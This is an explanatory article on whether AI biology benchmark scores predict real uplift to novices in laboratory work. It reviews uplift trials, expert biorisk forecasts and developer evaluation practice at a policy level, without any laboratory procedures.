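By the time of these trials, models were doing very well on written questions about laboratory work. The *Virology Capabilities Test*, from researchers at SecureBio and elsewhere, measures practical skill at troubleshooting virology experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within the experts' own specialties. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*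 (Justen, 2025) reports that o3 scored twice as well as the experts on the questions without images. OpenAI's o1 had already scored 59% on a set of virology questions from SecureBio in 2024.

Hong and colleagues chose the models for their laboratory trial partly because of their scores on this test, on ProtocolQA and on a set of cloning questions. The trial did not find a large benefit, which suggests that high scores on these proxies do not guarantee one in laboratory work.

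Zhang and colleagues tested a step in between: whether novices can get good answers from the models. They gave difficult problems on a computer to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Some used only the internet, and others could also use several models, including o3.

Access to the models made novices roughly three and a half times as accurate, raising their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, compared with 22% for experts. The questions are hard to guess because a person has to identify every correct statement in a list of four to ten. Random guessing on a list of four would succeed about 6% of the time, so novices with only the internet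 may have known almost nothing of use.

The comparison with experts favored the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had what the researchers called ample time. The comparison among novices also has weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, did the multiple-choice and short written tasks. They alternated between working with and without models instead of being randomly assigned, and they knew which condition they were in. Some of them came across the questions from two of the public tests online. Still, these problems seem unlikely to account for a gap as large as 5% versus 28%.

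A long virology design problem was an exception. The researchers gave every novice the scientific paper that described the key method, and novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers suspect that the models had little to add because novices could read the paper instead of searching for information. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. OpenAI's 2024 argument about hands-on skill is strongest if novices can already find good instructions, and on this task, novices who had them did no better with AI.

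### What people lose between the model and the bench

Novices using models often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, novices using models scored 25%, and experts scored 33%. On LAB-Bench, the source of ProtocolQA, the best model scored 61% by itself and novices using models scored 42%.

Participants had no easy way of knowing that. Most tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. This caution is sensible for a beginner, but someone who knows too little to judge an answer may reject a right one as easily as a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring helps on a test where the models are usually better than the user, but in a laboratory it would cause serious setbacks when the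 models are wrong.

Hong's participants had similar trouble. Those with models sent them an average of 23 messages a day, but heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, and 40% never uploaded a picture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than from a description. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

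This last result is another reason for caution about OpenAI's expert probing, in which all six experts found o1-preview significantly useful.

Test questions such as those in ProtocolQA also give the model an accurate description of the problem, which a novice in the lab would have to supply before the model could help.

The two trials used different people and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much of the benefit disappears at each stage. But it's fairly clear that the benefit shrinks between written tests and laboratory work. Models alone scored highest on many of the written tests, novices using them improved a lot but scored lower than the models, and any gain in the laboratory was too small for a trial of 153 people to establish.

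### Was hands-on work the barrier?

The laboratory results support OpenAI's 2024 finding about novices better than anything the company published at the time. Hong's participants had a laboratory, all the materials, and stronger models than o1 with fewer safeguards, but about 95% of them failed to complete three separate harmless tasks. If most novices could not get that far with those models in eight weeks, they probably would not have completed a whole, more difficult project with o1.

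OpenAI's explanation, that the models cannot replace hands-on laboratory skills, fits the results less well. Researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, by practising sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. But more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. The evidence that models helped was also strongest for this task, so the models may have taught some of the tacit knowledge they were supposed to be unable to teach.

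Participants did badly at cloning mostly because they had trouble analysing DNA sequences and choosing the right materials, rather than because of poor manual skill. The models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no quicker to request the correct ones.

Cloning is also the task with the most direct counterpart among the proxies. According to Justen, several models had by then matched or beaten experts on Cloning Scenarios, the test OpenAI used for o1-preview. In the lab, cloning was the only task on which the group with models did worse. The gap was two participants, and the intervals for cloning and cell culture overlap so much that the models may have helped equally with both. Still, anyone using test scores to predict where novices would benefit most would have had good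 reason to choose cloning.

This suggests that a high proxy score can overstate how much a model helps novices, but a low score can also be misleading. GPT-5 scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, yet OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the model's suggested changes to a harmless cloning procedure made it 79 times as efficient. Scientists ran the experiments and gave the results to GPT-5, which selected what to try next.

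That experiment shows that a model can fail a troubleshooting test and still contribute something new and useful to laboratory work done by skilled people. It was not an uplift trial, because no comparison group of scientists tried to improve the procedure without GPT-5. The gain was also specific to one set-up.

Something similar happened in Zhang's trial on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a written test of very difficult questions. The best model scored 21% alone, while novices using models scored 28%. Testing the model alone would have underestimated what a novice could do with it. Part of that gain may have come from the web, though, because some participants found questions from the test online.

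None of this establishes how well proxy scores predict uplift in general. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to several models with different scores and see whether those with the higher-scoring models did better in the laboratory. Hong's trial shows that specialist-level scores do not guarantee a large benefit to novices, but because participants could switch between models freely, it can't show whether a model that scores 60% helps more than one that scores 40%. That question is just as important for rating models, because OpenAI uses the scores to decide when a new model needs closer examination.

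### From a test score to the risk of an epidemic

Some researchers have tried to connect proxy scores directly to real-world risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

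Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that a capability they thought was at least five years away had already increased the risk fivefold.

There are reasons not to take the estimates so literally. The same experts gave a median risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. This was slightly lower than their estimate for a high test score, although enabling non-experts to make a virus would be far more alarming, since it is close to the ability that the score is supposed to warn of. Perhaps the experts assumed that an AI good enough to beat the virologists by early 2026 would be dangerous in many other ways, or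 perhaps people can't make fine distinctions between such small probabilities.

In a later survey, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for similar estimates in connection with Hong's trial, after o3 had passed the virology threshold. The median estimate was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars of damage, but it gives no sign that forecasters who could have known about o3's score thought the risk was five times as high.

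The 77 forecasters also predicted the trial's results, and most were too optimistic about the novices. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks with the internet and 27% with models, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The 17 virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. People who know a technique well may forget how hard it was to learn. Such errors are a problem for a company that asks experts to estimate what novices could do with its models, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent. The experts overestimated the danger in this trial, but they could underestimate it in other cases.

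After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeed with models and 5% without. Their median estimate for that case was 0.7%, so they thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the risk. That seems more sensible than a fivefold increase in response to a written test, because a laboratory result removes one of the main uncertainties but leaves others, such as whether anyone would try and whether they could obtain the materials.

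All these figures are medians of widely differing forecasts. In the first of the two later surveys, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The medians help show which evidence changes people's minds, but they are a poor basis for deciding how dangerous a particular model is.

### What nobody has tested

Neither Hong's trial nor the Los Alamos study included experts, the people for whom the Medium level was designed, so there is no comparable evidence on whether o1 made experts better at laboratory work. OpenAI's finding that o1 could help experts reproduce a known threat still rests on written work and opinion. Experts might well gain more than novices, since they can ask precise questions and spot mistakes, but they also have less to learn.

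The models have also improved since the trial. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and warned against using them to estimate the worst that AI could do. OpenAI's 2026 models outscored every human expert on some of SecureBio's tests, and people are getting more practice at using AI. Forecasters expected that if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, only 7% of novices would finish the core tasks with AI. They had erred in opposite directions on the first trial and the virology test.

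Repeating such a trial for every release is impractical. The Los Alamos researchers proposed running a few large trials, perhaps through a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps, and then building quick tests around those points. The Carnegie Endowment had suggested something similar in 2024. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was investing in wet-lab studies of novices doing harmless tasks.

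In November 2026, developers were still releasing models before they had this kind of evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared Beam, Reflection's new model, with a rival model, Kimi K3, to see whether releasing Beam would add to the existing risk. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody checked whether the plans would work. Reflection said its laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, were at an early stage.
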